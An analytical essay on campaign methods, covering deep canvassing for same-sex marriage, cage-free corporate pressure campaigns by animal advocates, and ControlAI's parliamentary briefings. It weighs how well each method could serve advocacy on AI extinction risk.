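Maine's voters repealed a same-sex marriage law in 2009, by 53% to 47%, even though its defenders spent $5 million and their opponents $2.5 million, according to Bangor Daily News' *Gay marriage supporters announce campaign name, manager* (2012). Campaigners for same-sex marriage then tried long conversations, and had 172,096 of them with about 125,000 people between March 2011 and November 2012. Volunteers held just over a third of the conversations, and paid staff held the rest.

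In Minnesota, Republican legislators put a constitutional ban on same-sex marriage on the November 2012 ballot. The campaign against it recruited about 27,000 volunteers by MinnPost's estimate, or 23,000 according to *Tick Tock*, a radio report from inside the campaign (Aslanian, 2012). According to CBS News' *How Much?*, the campaign also spent $12.4 million in 2012, against $5.6 million for the other side. It bought $1 million of advertising time in advance to answer the attacks it expected, and its opponents bought $3 million.

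The adverts and the conversations had the same message. In one advert, an 86-year-old Republican described his shock when his son came out as gay, and how he grew to want the same happiness for him. Volunteers asked voters what marriage meant to them. The campaign hoped that people who had already talked about this would be less frightened by the adverts about schools.

Both campaigns won, as did those in Maryland and Washington. The Minnesota vote also helped Democrats take the legislature, which legalised same-sex marriage the next year. But according to Freedom to Marry, one of the four campaigns did not use long conversations.

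### What happens at the door?

In Maine, volunteers had at least 45 minutes of training before each canvass, and many needed several attempts before they felt comfortable. They had a list of open questions rather than a speech. A typical conversation took about seven minutes:

1. The canvasser asks the voter to rate their support for same-sex marriage, usually on a five-point scale. If the voter feels strongly either way, the canvasser soon moves on.
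2. The canvasser asks for the most important reason behind the rating, then why that reason matters.
3. They talk about real experience. Is the voter married, and what has marriage meant? Does the voter know any gay people, and how would it feel if they got married?
4. The canvasser tells a story that fits the voter's concern. For a religious voter, it might be about a devout relative who came to support same-sex marriage.
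5. The canvasser brings the conversation back to actual gay couples.

The voter is supposed to do two-thirds of the talking. In later versions, the canvasser finishes by asking whether the conversation has changed the voter's mind and why, so that the voter states the reasons.

### The fabricated study

In December 2014 the journal *Science* published a study by Michael LaCour, a graduate student, and Donald Green, an established political scientist. It seemed to show that the method worked very well. Smithsonian Magazine's *One Conversation Can Change Same-Sex Marriage Opponents' Minds* reported that one talk with a gay canvasser could strongly shift opponents' views, and that the change lasted a year.

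David Broockman and Joshua Kalla noticed problems when they tried to repeat the study. *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* (Broockman, Kalla and Aronow, 2015) showed that voters' supposed starting attitudes were statistically indistinguishable from those in an existing national survey, and that the later changes looked like perfectly regular random noise. *Science* retracted the paper nine days later. Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016) reports that LaCour had admitted falsifying some details. But he denied the wider accusations and said he couldn't prove his case because the original data no longer existed, according to PBS's *Face-to-face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study says*.

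Los Angeles canvassers had really been having the conversations. The retraction left no evidence about whether they worked.

### The experiments that followed

Broockman and Kalla (2016) then ran a real experiment in Miami in June 2015. The county had recently banned discrimination against transgender people, and campaigners feared a backlash. The researchers invited 68,378 voters by post to take what looked like an unrelated survey, and 1,825 did. They randomly assigned half to a conversation about transgender people and half to one about recycling. The 56 canvassers got 501 people to come to the door. In the conversation about transgender people, canvassers asked voters about a time when someone had judged them for being different, then suggested that transgender people often feel the same way.

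People who had that conversation were still more accepting three months later than people who hadn't. Their warmth towards transgender people had risen by about 10 points on a "feeling thermometer", more than Americans' warmth towards gay people rose between 1998 and 2012. An attack advert lowered support for the law in both groups, but the gap between them remained, as the Minnesota campaign had hoped.

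The effect on political views was less certain. The first two surveys found no difference in support for the law. A difference of about a third of a point on a seven-point scale appeared only after the researchers added a definition of "transgender" to the question.

Kalla and Broockman reported three larger experiments in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (2019; published in a journal in 2020). The table compares them with the Miami experiment. Effects are in standard deviations, averaged over everyone who answered the door or phone, including those who soon ended the conversation. An effect of 0.08 would move a person from the middle of the group to ahead of about 53 people in 100.

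| Experiment | People reached, including comparison group | What canvassers used | Effect | Last survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender people, Miami, 2015 | 501 | Personal stories and a video | 0.16 | 3 months |
| Unauthorised immigrants, three areas, 2018 | 2,374 | Personal stories and arguments | 0.08 | About 4.5 months |
| Same experiment | | Arguments only | 0.02, indistinguishable from zero | About 4.5 months |
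| Transgender people, four cities, 2016 | 1,858 | Personal stories and a video | 0.08 | 1 month |
| Same experiment | | Video story only | 0.08 | 1 month |
| Transgender people, same cities, by phone | 2,637 | Personal stories | 0.04 | 1 month |

The immigration experiment is the most informative because some of its conversations included the arguments but not the stories. Those conversations changed almost nothing. They were also shorter, at 5 minutes rather than 11, but length probably doesn't explain the difference. In the next experiment, a shorter conversation around a stranger's video worked about as well as a longer one with personal stories.

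The later effects were half the size of Miami's or less. The groups doing the canvassing had less experience, and first results in a new field often turn out to be too high. Phone calls had the smallest effect, partly because many people hung up early. Among those who stayed to talk, the effect was 0.08, close to the 0.10 for doorstep conversations on the same subject. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) compared different kinds of story and found support for "perspective-getting", or hearing about another person's experiences. The same two researchers ran all of these experiments, so results from other teams would be valuable.

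### What does a changed mind cost?

The immigration experiment raised the share of pro-immigrant policies that people supported by 2.2 percentage points, averaged over everyone who came to the door. Among those who talked, the increase was roughly 3.3 points. At that rate, winning one new supporter for a policy takes about 30 conversations.

Volunteers in Maine had about four conversations in a doorstep shift. If a shift lasts four hours and a paid canvasser costs $30 an hour, including training and travel, each conversation costs $30 and each new supporter costs about $900. The hourly cost and shift length are assumptions, and the 2.2-point effect just missed the usual test of statistical significance, so the true cost could be half as much or many times more. Counting people who came to support a policy strongly would lower the estimate to about $500.

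Even $500 is far more than the earlier Super Bowl calculation's figure of about $70 per lasting change of mind, but the $70 was hypothetical. In the immigration experiment, researchers measured the effect more than four months later. Volunteers save a campaign the wages, but they would still spend about 30 hours on each new supporter.

At the same rate, talking to 125,000 people in Maine would have won about 4,000 supporters, but the campaign won by nearly 40,000 votes. Marriage may have been an easier subject than immigration, and the campaign's own test of its phone calls found a much larger effect, of up to 12.2% on an index of support. This calculation also leaves out volunteers' conversations with their own families. Even so, the conversations probably didn't decide the result by themselves.

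### What else changed people's minds?

National support for same-sex marriage was already rising quickly, from 40% in 2009 to 50% in May 2012, according to Gallup. That rise could explain most of Maine's reversal without any canvassing.

The most popular explanation is personal contact. WGBH's *How gay marriage won* (2021) says that, according to polls, the largest reason for the shift was people realising they knew someone gay. As more people came out, others discovered that a colleague or a nephew was gay. But people aren't always good at explaining why they changed their minds, and coming out is easier where attitudes have already softened. Contact also fits the theory behind deep canvassing, in which the canvasser tells the voter a story that the voter hasn't heard from a relative.

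Generational replacement, in which younger people with different views take the place of older ones, explains less. The sociologist Dawn Baunach estimated in 2011 that it accounted for about a third of the change between 1988 and 2006, and that the rest came from people changing their minds. Replacement is also too slow to shift opinion by ten points in three years.

The courts had a mixed effect. Harvard Law School's *How same-sex marriage came to be* describes how judges in Hawaii ruled for same-sex couples in the 1990s, before most voters were ready. The state's voters rejected same-sex marriage by 69% to 31% in 1998, and similar bans followed across the country. But the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015, when a majority of Americans already supported it. The judges might have ruled the same way without the 2012 victories, but those victories made it much harder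 to claim that voters would never accept same-sex marriage.

### Would it work for AI?

Nearly every voter has some experience of marriage, and many know a gay couple, but nobody has lived through a disaster caused by superintelligence. The case for worrying about one is mostly an argument about the future, and arguments alone failed in the immigration experiment.

The method can still work, because it doesn't need direct experience. Most people in Miami had probably never talked to a transgender person about their life, so canvassers asked voters about something they had been through themselves. Someone canvassing about AI risk could ask about a time a company made a decision that affected the voter's family and nobody would take responsibility. Or they could play a short video of an engineer explaining why they left an AI company, since a stranger's story worked in the second experiment.

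But all of these experiments tried to make people more accepting of a stigmatised group. Worrying about a technology is a different kind of attitude, so the results may not apply. The stories voters tell could also move the conversation from superintelligence to lost jobs.

Canvassing would also bring in few new supporters. If all of the 600 or so members PauseAI had in mid-2025 did one doorstep shift a month, together they would win about 80 a month, some of whom would already have been worried about AI. Canvassing might be more valuable for its effect on the canvassers. Most of the canvassers in Miami kept volunteering after the study ended, and PauseAI needs people who can talk calmly to a stranger who disagrees.

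An older marriage campaign may be a better model for an AI-risk movement. From late 2005, MassEquality, a group defending same-sex marriage in Massachusetts, used 14 to 25 paid canvassers, helped by volunteers, to find people who already agreed. They asked each supporter to sign a postcard to their state legislator, then handed them a mobile phone to call the legislator from the doorstep. Freedom to Marry reports 25,000 conversations. In June 2007, a proposal to put a same-sex marriage ban on the ballot got 45 votes in the legislature, five short of what it needed.

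## Why did animal advocates move money from leaflets to pressure on companies?

In the mid-2010s, farmed-animal groups began to use their supporters much as MassEquality had, but to press food companies instead of legislators. These groups are the closest parallel to AI-risk groups because the two share some donors and ways of thinking. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds AI safety, paid for a significant part of the company campaigns. Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities to donors, tried to measure what each method achieved. Michael Dickens, who recalculated the ranking of AI-safety YouTubers, published his own estimate of the company campaigns in 2016.

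### Counting people who gave up meat

For years, animal advocates' standard method was to persuade people one at a time to eat fewer animals. *Leafleting Intervention Report* (Greig, 2017) describes volunteers and paid workers standing on college paths, saying something like "help animals" and holding out booklets about farms. The American group Vegan Outreach gave out about 2.6 million of these booklets in 2015. Other groups bought Facebook adverts that led to a video of cruelty on farms.

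Early results looked strong but were unreliable. PETA, a large animal-rights group, surveyed people who had received its vegetarian starter guide, and 23% said they had gone from eating meat to being vegan. The survey had no comparison group, and people who liked the guide were probably the most likely to reply.

In 2013 Animal Charity Evaluators tried to run a better study. Volunteers on ten campuses handed out either a vegan leaflet or one about cruel dog breeders. Seven to nine weeks later, other volunteers went back and offered students a small treat to fill in a survey about their diet and which leaflet they had received. Only 23 students remembered just the dog leaflet, while 123 remembered a vegan one and 477 remembered neither. This seriously weakened the study, because the researchers had to compare the 123 mostly with students who had taken no leaflet and had not been randomly assigned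 to that group.

Seven of the 123 said they had stopped eating red meat, which the researchers took as support for leafleting. But five students claimed to have received a leaflet that the researchers had made up, with a picture of a cat. Of those who called themselves vegetarian or vegan, 45% reported eating some kind of meat. Among students who remembered a vegan leaflet, those most inclined to give socially approved answers reported the largest cuts in meat.

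By 2017 there were six field trials, and Greig pooled them. The combined results were consistent with leaflets having no effect on how much red meat, poultry, fish, eggs or dairy people ate. For red meat and poultry, the best estimate was a slight increase. Greig doubted that leaflets made people eat more meat, and judged every trial to have at least one serious risk of bias. But one leafleter Greig interviewed suggested it could happen if readers gave up beef and ate chicken instead. Because chickens are much smaller than cows, that would put more animals on farms.

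### The Facebook trial

Mercy For Animals, one of the groups buying adverts, paid for a larger test, described in *Do Online Videos of Farmed Animal Cruelty Change People’s Diets and Attitudes?* (Cooney, 2016). The group showed adverts to girls and women aged 13 to 25. Half of those who clicked went to the usual cruelty video, and the other half to a page about tropical diseases. Two to four months later, about 800 from each half answered a survey that didn't mention the advert.

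According to Animal Charity Evaluators' *Results and tentative conclusions* (2016), people who got the cruelty video reported eating 3% more animal products than the others, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. But they were more likely to call themselves vegetarian and to say they meant to eat less meat, so intentions changed more than behaviour, as they had after *An Inconvenient Truth*.

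Cooney thought a proper answer would have needed tens or hundreds of thousands of people, while Animal Charity Evaluators put it at about 3,200 in each group. They were considering effects of different sizes. The smaller figure is enough to confirm an effect of 3%, but Cooney pointed out that online adverts are so cheap that a cut of even 0.1% could make them worthwhile. Detecting an effect thirty times smaller takes 900 times as many people, or nearly three million in each group. An AI-risk group would have the same difficulty in testing whether a video produces volunteers, since one volunteer per thousand viewers might justify the cost.

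Some later results were a little better. Greig cites a randomised study by Macdonald, Caldwell and Boese in which people who read an appeal to eat less meat reported eating about one serving less a week. But that study relied on self-reports too. Another team handed out pamphlets at a college and avoided self-reports by tracking over 200,000 purchases in its dining halls. They found no lasting effect on students as a whole.

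### What actually moved the money?

The experiments seem to have mattered less than one might expect. Mercy For Animals said its trial would not change what it spent on adverts. Animal Charity Evaluators substantially lowered its estimate of the adverts' effect but kept recommending the same charities, although a commenter complained that two of them spent over a quarter of their budgets on online adverts. Even in 2017, the three experienced leafleters Greig interviewed thought adverts worked better than leaflets.

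All three also thought campaigns against companies worked better, and those campaigns had started winning before the Facebook results came out. McDonald's promised in 2015 to stop buying eggs from caged hens in the United States, and many companies followed. Open Philanthropy began making large grants for such campaigns early in 2016. The charity Animal Equality raised its spending on corporate campaigns from about $10,000 in 2013 to about $1.2 million in 2018. Donors could count the pledges these campaigns won, while leafleting groups could report little besides how many leaflets they had handed out.

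Direct Action Everywhere's *dear animal advocates focus on society not individuals* (2016), from a group known for disruptive protest, used the Facebook trial to argue against trying to convert individuals. But the trial's disappointing results for adverts couldn't show that another method would work. Nobody seems to have randomly chosen which companies would face a campaign, so advocates were comparing a method that had done badly in experiments with an untested one.

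### How does a cage-free campaign work?

Farms keep many hens in wire cages too small for them to spread their wings. A campaign usually starts in private, when a charity's staff ask a company that buys eggs to promise in writing to buy only cage-free ones by a certain date. If the company refuses or doesn't answer, they warn that they will campaign publicly. Then supporters send messages to its executives, fill its social media pages with complaints and protest outside its shops or head office. The charity may also release footage from an undercover investigation. The pressure grows until the company signs or the charity gives up and picks another target. As part of the settlement, campaigners sometimes agree to take down their public material.

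The success of a polite first meeting probably depends on the threat of a pressure campaign. *Corporate cage free campaigns*, a weak source because it is a set of personal notes, reports campaigner Carley Betts's view that polite messages alone never get companies to sign. If she is right, a company that agrees at the first meeting may do so because it saw what a campaign did to a competitor.

Paid staff do the research, negotiation and investigations, and track each pledge. Volunteers mostly provide the threat of protest, which doesn't take many people. In October 2026, just over fifty advocates gathered in Bangkok to press ten international companies about their promises, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a campaign press release. A group that size outside a hotel can embarrass its owner in front of the guests, whereas the same number of voters would hardly worry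 a senator.

Much of this is mobilising rather than organising. The Humane League, an American charity, runs many of these campaigns. Its *THESE HOUSEHOLD BRANDS BROKE THEIR WORD* (2026) has a form that sends a supporter's message to decision-makers at four food companies, much like PauseAI's email tool. But someone still has to recruit the supporters and arrange the protests, and leaflets turned out to be useful for this. Rachel Black of the Humane League told Greig that leafleting was important for building support for corporate campaigns. All three leafleters said it suited people who were new to activism.

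### What did a dollar buy?

In 2019 the researcher Saulius Šimčikas tried to estimate the effect of every such campaign in the world from 2005 to 2018, including those for broilers (chickens raised for meat). Rethink Priorities published his result under the title *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar*. A year of chicken life here means one chicken living for a year in better conditions, though it may still suffer, since cage-free hens often spend their lives in crowded barns.

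The table shows his main assumptions about eggs. Each range is one that he was 90% confident contained the truth.

| Assumption | Range |
|---|---|
| Hens covered by pledges that would otherwise be in cages | 240–390 million |
| Share of those hens that companies would really move out of cages | 48–84% |
| Years for which a pledge makes a difference | 4–36 |
| Spending on cage-free campaigns | $36–84 million |

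With mid-range round figures, 315 million hens times two-thirds times Šimčikas's average of 15 years is about 3 billion hen-years. Dividing that by $60 million gives roughly 50 hen-years per dollar. The result depends most on the number of years, and Šimčikas admitted that his reasoning did little to narrow that down.

For comparison, Greig thought a dollar spent on leaflets could have an effect anywhere between removing two years of farmed animal life and adding two years. The units differ, because a leaflet that works prevents an animal from being born on a farm, while a company's pledge only improves its life there. But on these figures, pressure on companies looks much better unless pledges improve animals' lives only very slightly.

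Rethink Priorities also notes that the estimate leaves out the value of volunteers' time, as PauseAI's budget does, and the cost of making companies keep their promises. One charity, Compassion in World Farming, assigned half of its total cost to that follow-up. If enforcement cost as much as all the spending up to 2018, the estimate would fall by half. The estimate is also an average, and Open Philanthropy later judged that its next dollar would achieve about a fifth as much, or roughly 2 to 24 years.

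### Have the companies kept their promises?

By mid-2025, companies had fulfilled 92% of the cage-free pledges due in 2024 or earlier, up from 89% a year before, according to Sarfas's *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*. This is a share of pledges, not hens, so a small hotel chain can count as much as a huge supermarket chain. The companies that chose early deadlines were probably also those that found it easiest to change.

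Far more pledges came due in 2025. Open Wing Alliance (2026), a coalition of 84 animal groups, put the number at over 1,000. These have gone less well. Walmart backed away from its promise, and Kroger, another large American grocer, missed its deadline, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*. The failures are worse in Asia. The hotel company IHG reported that 99.2% of its American hotels met its commitment in 2025, but none in Greater China did. In its latest figures, Unilever reached 100% in Europe and North America but only 7% in Asia and Oceania, and it has said it will drop the global target.

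The share of hens that are cage-free is a better measure of progress than the pledges are. In early 2016, under 6% of American laying hens were cage-free. The Humane League's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026) says that nearly half are now. Šimčikas calculated that the share would have reached 62–80% by 2026 if every company had kept its word. So the country has roughly three-fifths to three-quarters of the cage-free hens that the pledges required, though some of them are cage-free because of state laws. Companies broke their promises on a large scale, but the increase over ten years was still enormous.

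The charities try to get companies to keep their pledges by publishing lists of those that have kept, missed or quietly deleted them. Companies mostly report on themselves, so outsiders can disagree about the facts. In January 2026, for example, the Open Wing Alliance named Shake Shack for not showing that it had met its deadline, while Tasting Table's *Chick-Fil-A Is Breaking Its Promise To Only Use Cage-Free Eggs By 2026* lists Shake Shack among the chains that managed to find cage-free eggs.

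### Would it have happened anyway?

Some of the shift to cage-free eggs would have happened without the campaigns. The cage-free share was already rising slightly in the United States before most of them began, and Germany had almost finished switching. Šimčikas allowed for this by leaving out 18–26% of the American hens and 20–50% of those elsewhere. Still, in March 2015 a report backed by McDonald's and other large food companies largely endorsed keeping hens in "enriched" cages. McDonald's made its cage-free promise later that year, so the industry doesn't seem to have been going cage-free on its own.

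The law is a more serious rival explanation. In 2008 Californians voted to ban the smallest cages, and Animal Charity Evaluators has credited work on that ballot with leading to the McDonald's pledge. Supporters of that measure and two later ones in California and Massachusetts spent about $25.7 million, which Šimčikas left out. Including it would raise the cost of the cage-free campaigns by between 30% and 70%.

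The ballots also make it less clear that pressure beats persuasion, because winning one takes a majority of voters. The Humane League says that 85% of American adults find it unacceptable to keep hens in cages. Leaflets, undercover films and ballot adverts may have helped to create that opinion, or people may dislike the idea as soon as they hear it. Either way, a company that defended cages would have been defending something its customers disliked. The leaflet and Facebook trials measured what people ate a few months later, so they couldn't have detected a slow change in opinion.

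### Would it work on AI companies?

Animal advocates used a small number of committed supporters to embarrass companies with brands to protect over a practice that most people dislike but rarely think about. This didn't require most people to share the advocates' beliefs or stop eating eggs. Many people similarly worry about AI without thinking about it much, and the AI companies are few and well known, so the same approach could produce some concessions.

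The main difference is how much each campaign asks of a company. Tasting Table puts the extra cost of a cage-free egg at 1.6 cents. A grocer who changes supplier still sells eggs, but an AI company that stops developing more powerful models gives up the business its investors paid for. It would also fear losing its customers to rivals that carried on. Protests outside its offices, however large, are unlikely to outweigh those losses.

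Partial success also achieves less with AI companies than with food companies. Most of the hens benefit if nine food companies in ten keep their promises, but a single AI company can still build superintelligence after the other nine agree not to. Campaigners against cages could also begin with the easiest of several hundred companies and use each success to press the next, whereas AI campaigners have only a handful of leading developers to target.

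An AI company is more like the egg farmer than the grocer. Farmers invested in cage-free barns once their big customers had promised to buy cage-free eggs, so campaigners rarely needed to persuade the farmers themselves. AI-risk groups could similarly ask banks, hospitals and universities to buy AI only from companies that allow independent safety tests before release. These buyers would give up little, and PauseAI already has volunteers who work in such places. This could lead to testing or openness, but a buyer can't easily use a contract to prevent research it never sees.

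Pressure on AI companies is probably most useful for requests of that size. PauseAI's letter to Demis Hassabis accused Google DeepMind of breaking a promise about safety reporting, which is much like publishing a list of companies that still buy eggs from caged hens. The hunger strikers outside the AI companies asked for far more and got nothing. Small promises can also help with larger ones, because a company that has already paid to change has less reason to oppose a law that makes its competitors do the same. Josh Balk, who worked on both kinds of campaign at the Humane Society of the United States, said that legislators and companies each want to know what the other is doing.

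## Does briefing politicians directly beat both?

A campaign group can also skip the public and the companies and talk directly to legislators. ControlAI has done this since December 2024 and is the best-documented AI-risk campaign, although most of the figures come from ControlAI or its allies.

ControlAI's founder argues that most politicians have never heard that superintelligence could cause extinction, and that they won't accept the sacrifices needed to prevent it until they understand the danger (Andrea, 2026). So ControlAI tries to meet everyone involved in the decision, explain the danger bluntly and ask each of them to take a public position. This is still persuasion, but it targets a few thousand people instead of millions.

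### From a cold email to an amendment

The method has five steps:

1. Staff contact politicians they have never met and ask for a meeting.
2. They brief those who agree, in person or online.
3. They ask each one to sign a short statement.
4. They encourage signatories to speak out, for example in a newspaper article.
5. Signatories then use their powers in Parliament, such as asking for a debate or proposing a change to a bill.

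The statement is milder than ControlAI's own position. It notes that leading scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, and says superintelligent systems would compromise security. It asks the UK to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation" but doesn't mention a ban, so a Labour MP who signs is only asking a Labour government to keep its promise.

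According to lgonza, about three policy staff had won 125 signatories in sixteen months by 5 May 2026. They started with no contacts in Parliament and held more than 160 meetings. Of the politicians they briefed who didn't already support the campaign, about 48.5% went on to sign. If each meeting was with one politician, meetings produced roughly 80 of the signatures, and the other 45 or so came by email or before a meeting began. Politicians who agree to discuss superintelligence are probably easier to convince than those who ignore the invitation, so ControlAI shouldn't expect half of the rest to sign.

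The signatories also have different powers. Thirty-two of the 125 sat in devolved legislatures, which can't regulate AI for the whole country. The other 93 were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 were MPs, or 7% of the Commons.

Recruitment seems to have slowed. ControlAI had more than 110 signatories by the end of January 2026, about eight per month of work, but it added at most 15 in the next three months. In July, Sobel still described the coalition as "over 125". The most sympathetic politicians may have signed first, or staff may have turned to drafting legislation.

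### What happened to the amendment?

Signatories had secured two debates in the House of Lords by early 2026. In March Alex Sobel proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, to a cyber security bill. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* lists George Freeman, a former Conservative science minister, among the 11 MPs who supported the amendment.

The amendment would have let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems running in it, during an emergency that threatened catastrophe. Data centres would have had to install the equipment needed to obey such an order and practise using it. The government would also have had to report every six months on possible causes of an emergency, including the development of "superintelligent AI". The proposal was modest by ControlAI's standards, because it would not have stopped anyone from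 building superintelligence abroad. The full text is in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

MPs debated Sobel's amendment on 16 June along with many others. They voted on only three, not including Sobel's, and rejected all three, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The bill then went to the Lords without Sobel's amendment.

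The idea kept some support there for a while. In July, parliamentarians complained that the bill had an "AI-shaped hole in it" (Howse, 2026, *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*). In September, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, tabled a similar shutdown power. The government rejected it on 11 September, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home would not stop others from developing them elsewhere (LBC, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*).

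On 19 October the government tabled its own AI amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it would help officials learn how cyber incidents involving AI happen and prevent repeats. That is closer to another backbench amendment from June, which would have sent data on such incidents to the government's AI Security Institute, than to a kill switch. ControlAI may have helped draw attention to the gap in the bill, but it was not alone, as PauseAI UK (2026) had sent a parliamentary committee its own evidence on the bill in January.

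### Canada, Germany and the United States

ControlAI has repeated the first steps abroad with very few people. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. Parliament then held hearings on AI risk, where ControlAI's founder, a colleague and several outside experts testified. ControlAI credits its own work for the hearings. It also had one employee in Germany, and the number of lawmakers briefed across the two countries rose from about 50 to over 100 between January and March 2026.

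In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months. Most of these meetings were therefore with aides, who can pass arguments on to their bosses but can't sponsor a bill.

Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bills to ban superintelligence were still in committee in November. The bills go further than the ban ControlAI wants, since they would also halt work on systems trained with more than 10^25 computing operations until a federal safety review was running, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violations. It is unclear whether Sanders and Casar used ControlAI's draft.

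### What did the public add?

ControlAI also has a sizeable public operation. By early 2026 it had worked with creators on 14 videos for channels with over 20 million combined subscribers, though that doesn't show how many people watched. It runs the email tool that the Siliconversations video promoted. More than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States had used its tools to send over 160,000 messages to lawmakers, about five each, perhaps because an American can write to two senators and a representative at once.

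Its mailing list has more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them British. The British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails by May. lgonza credits those emails with about 5 to 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, compared with one for every two politicians briefed.

Emails look less wasteful when measured in hours of work. Three people working for sixteen months put in about 7,000 hours, or some 60 hours for each of the other signatures. If an email takes a supporter two minutes, 1,000 to 2,000 emails take 33 to 67 hours, and ControlAI doesn't pay for that time. But staff other than those three had to build the mailing list first.

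The estimate of 5 to 10 may also be too low, because it counts only politicians who signed as a result of emails alone. Suppose an MP gets six emails about superintelligence in the autumn, accepts an invitation to a ControlAI briefing in January, and signs at the end of it. Her signature is credited to the briefing, although she might never have agreed to attend without the emails. In the state-level experiments in New Hampshire and Michigan, contact from constituents had large effects on legislators' votes.

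The ten thousand emails were also spread thinly, at about 15 for each MP, and peers have no constituents to email them. Most of the emailing began in the second half of 2025, when some of the politicians who were easiest to persuade had probably already signed.

To test whether emails from constituents help, ControlAI could choose half of Britain's constituencies at random and ask its subscribers there to email their MPs a month before staff request a meeting. It could then compare how many MPs in each half accept a meeting and how many sign. If emails double the number of meetings, the mailing list is worth far more than ten signatures.

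ControlAI seems to want its supporters to do more than send emails. On its American site, it reports more than 195,000 messages to elected officials and invites people to join a local "Citizens Chapter". The chapters are a step towards organising if they train people to lead.

### ControlAI and eight other British campaigns

lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient in recent British history. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI could comment on a draft. They disclosed this and asked for criticism. They also recommend giving ControlAI more money.

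The table uses their figures, with a last column that divides the support gained by the years of parliamentary staff time.

| Campaign | Support gained | Time | Parliamentary staff | Per staff-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | About 3 | 31 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 parliamentarians | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 MPs | 12 months | 3–5 | 17–29 |
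| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 signatories | 3 years | 0.5–2, informal | 8–33 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 6–12 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Over 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 | 2–3 |
| Results UK (global poverty) | Over 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 6–8 | 1–2 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign pledge | 1,152 councillors | 2 months | 1–3 | Not comparable |
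| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | 12 months | Unknown | Not comparable |

ControlAI does well, but so does Zero Hour, which the authors consider perhaps its closest match. Zero Hour relied on pressure from constituents and had 75,523 registered supporters. It took four times as long as ControlAI to get twice as many signatures, with about half as many parliamentary staff. The People's Pledge won the support of nearly twice as many MPs as ControlAI in less time. The Big Ask had all 412 of its signatures within about 18 months, and looks slow only because the authors count the campaign's whole life.

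These campaigns had advantages that ControlAI lacked. Before the People's Pledge began, a poll found that 61% of the public wanted an EU referendum, and Boris Johnson signed the pledge within ten days of its launch. Most MPs already accepted that climate change was real. When ControlAI started, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI.

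But being first probably helped too. British parties had no settled position on superintelligence in 2025, so an MP could sign without defying their party. The comparison rates ControlAI's request as high-commitment, which seems too high for a statement about a promise the government had already made. It also includes only well-known, fairly successful campaigns. A group that briefed politicians for two years without success would be left out, so the comparison can't show how often the method fails.

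PauseAI UK's volunteers worked on the same issue in the same Parliament. They coordinated a letter signed by more than 60 British politicians and helped to organise a debate on AI safety in December 2025. ControlAI got about twice as many signatures and a similar kind of debate. The two groups may have approached many of the same politicians, so adding their totals could count some people twice.

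### Who gets to see ministers?

Backbench MPs and peers can speak, but ministers decide government policy. Official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 list at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. The industry had 314 of its meetings at the technology department, or about five a week, while ControlAI had none there. Google and its AI company DeepMind met that department's ministers 37 times. Everyone outside the industry had 28 meetings in total.

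ControlAI mostly sought out backbenchers, so this comparison between lobbyists isn't fair. Many of the company meetings may have been about investment or public services, and the records omit meetings with advisers. Still, a minister who hears from the industry every day will need a strong reason to act against it, and a list of backbenchers may not be enough.

ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by May 2026, but Andy Burnham took office only in July and would have needed convincing again. In November he promised to seek a G20 agreement and announced a cabinet committee on AI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, but he did not propose a ban. One commentator quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* thought it took a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a letter from the AI Security Institute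 to get him to take the subject seriously. The letter was also a direct briefing, but it came from his own officials rather than a campaign group.

### Do the signatures last?

Organisers think signatures like these are worth little, because a politician risks almost nothing by signing. When the industry objects or party managers lose patience, a politician with no voters behind her can quietly drop the subject. In Da Rui and Fournes's hypothetical example, a member of the European Parliament believed her briefing but did nothing about it.

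Some of ControlAI's signatories have done much more than sign its statement. Sobel followed his amendment with the bill to ban superintelligence. John McDonnell, a Labour MP, backed the amendment and then signed the letter asking Burnham to support Sobel's bill. Stan reports that the letter's 70 or more signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The letter asked for much more than the original statement did. If everyone who signed it had also signed the statement, about three-quarters of ControlAI's Westminster supporters would have gone on to back the stronger demand. The true share is probably lower, since the letter may have attracted new people, and it appeared the week Jacob Coxon left Anthropic.

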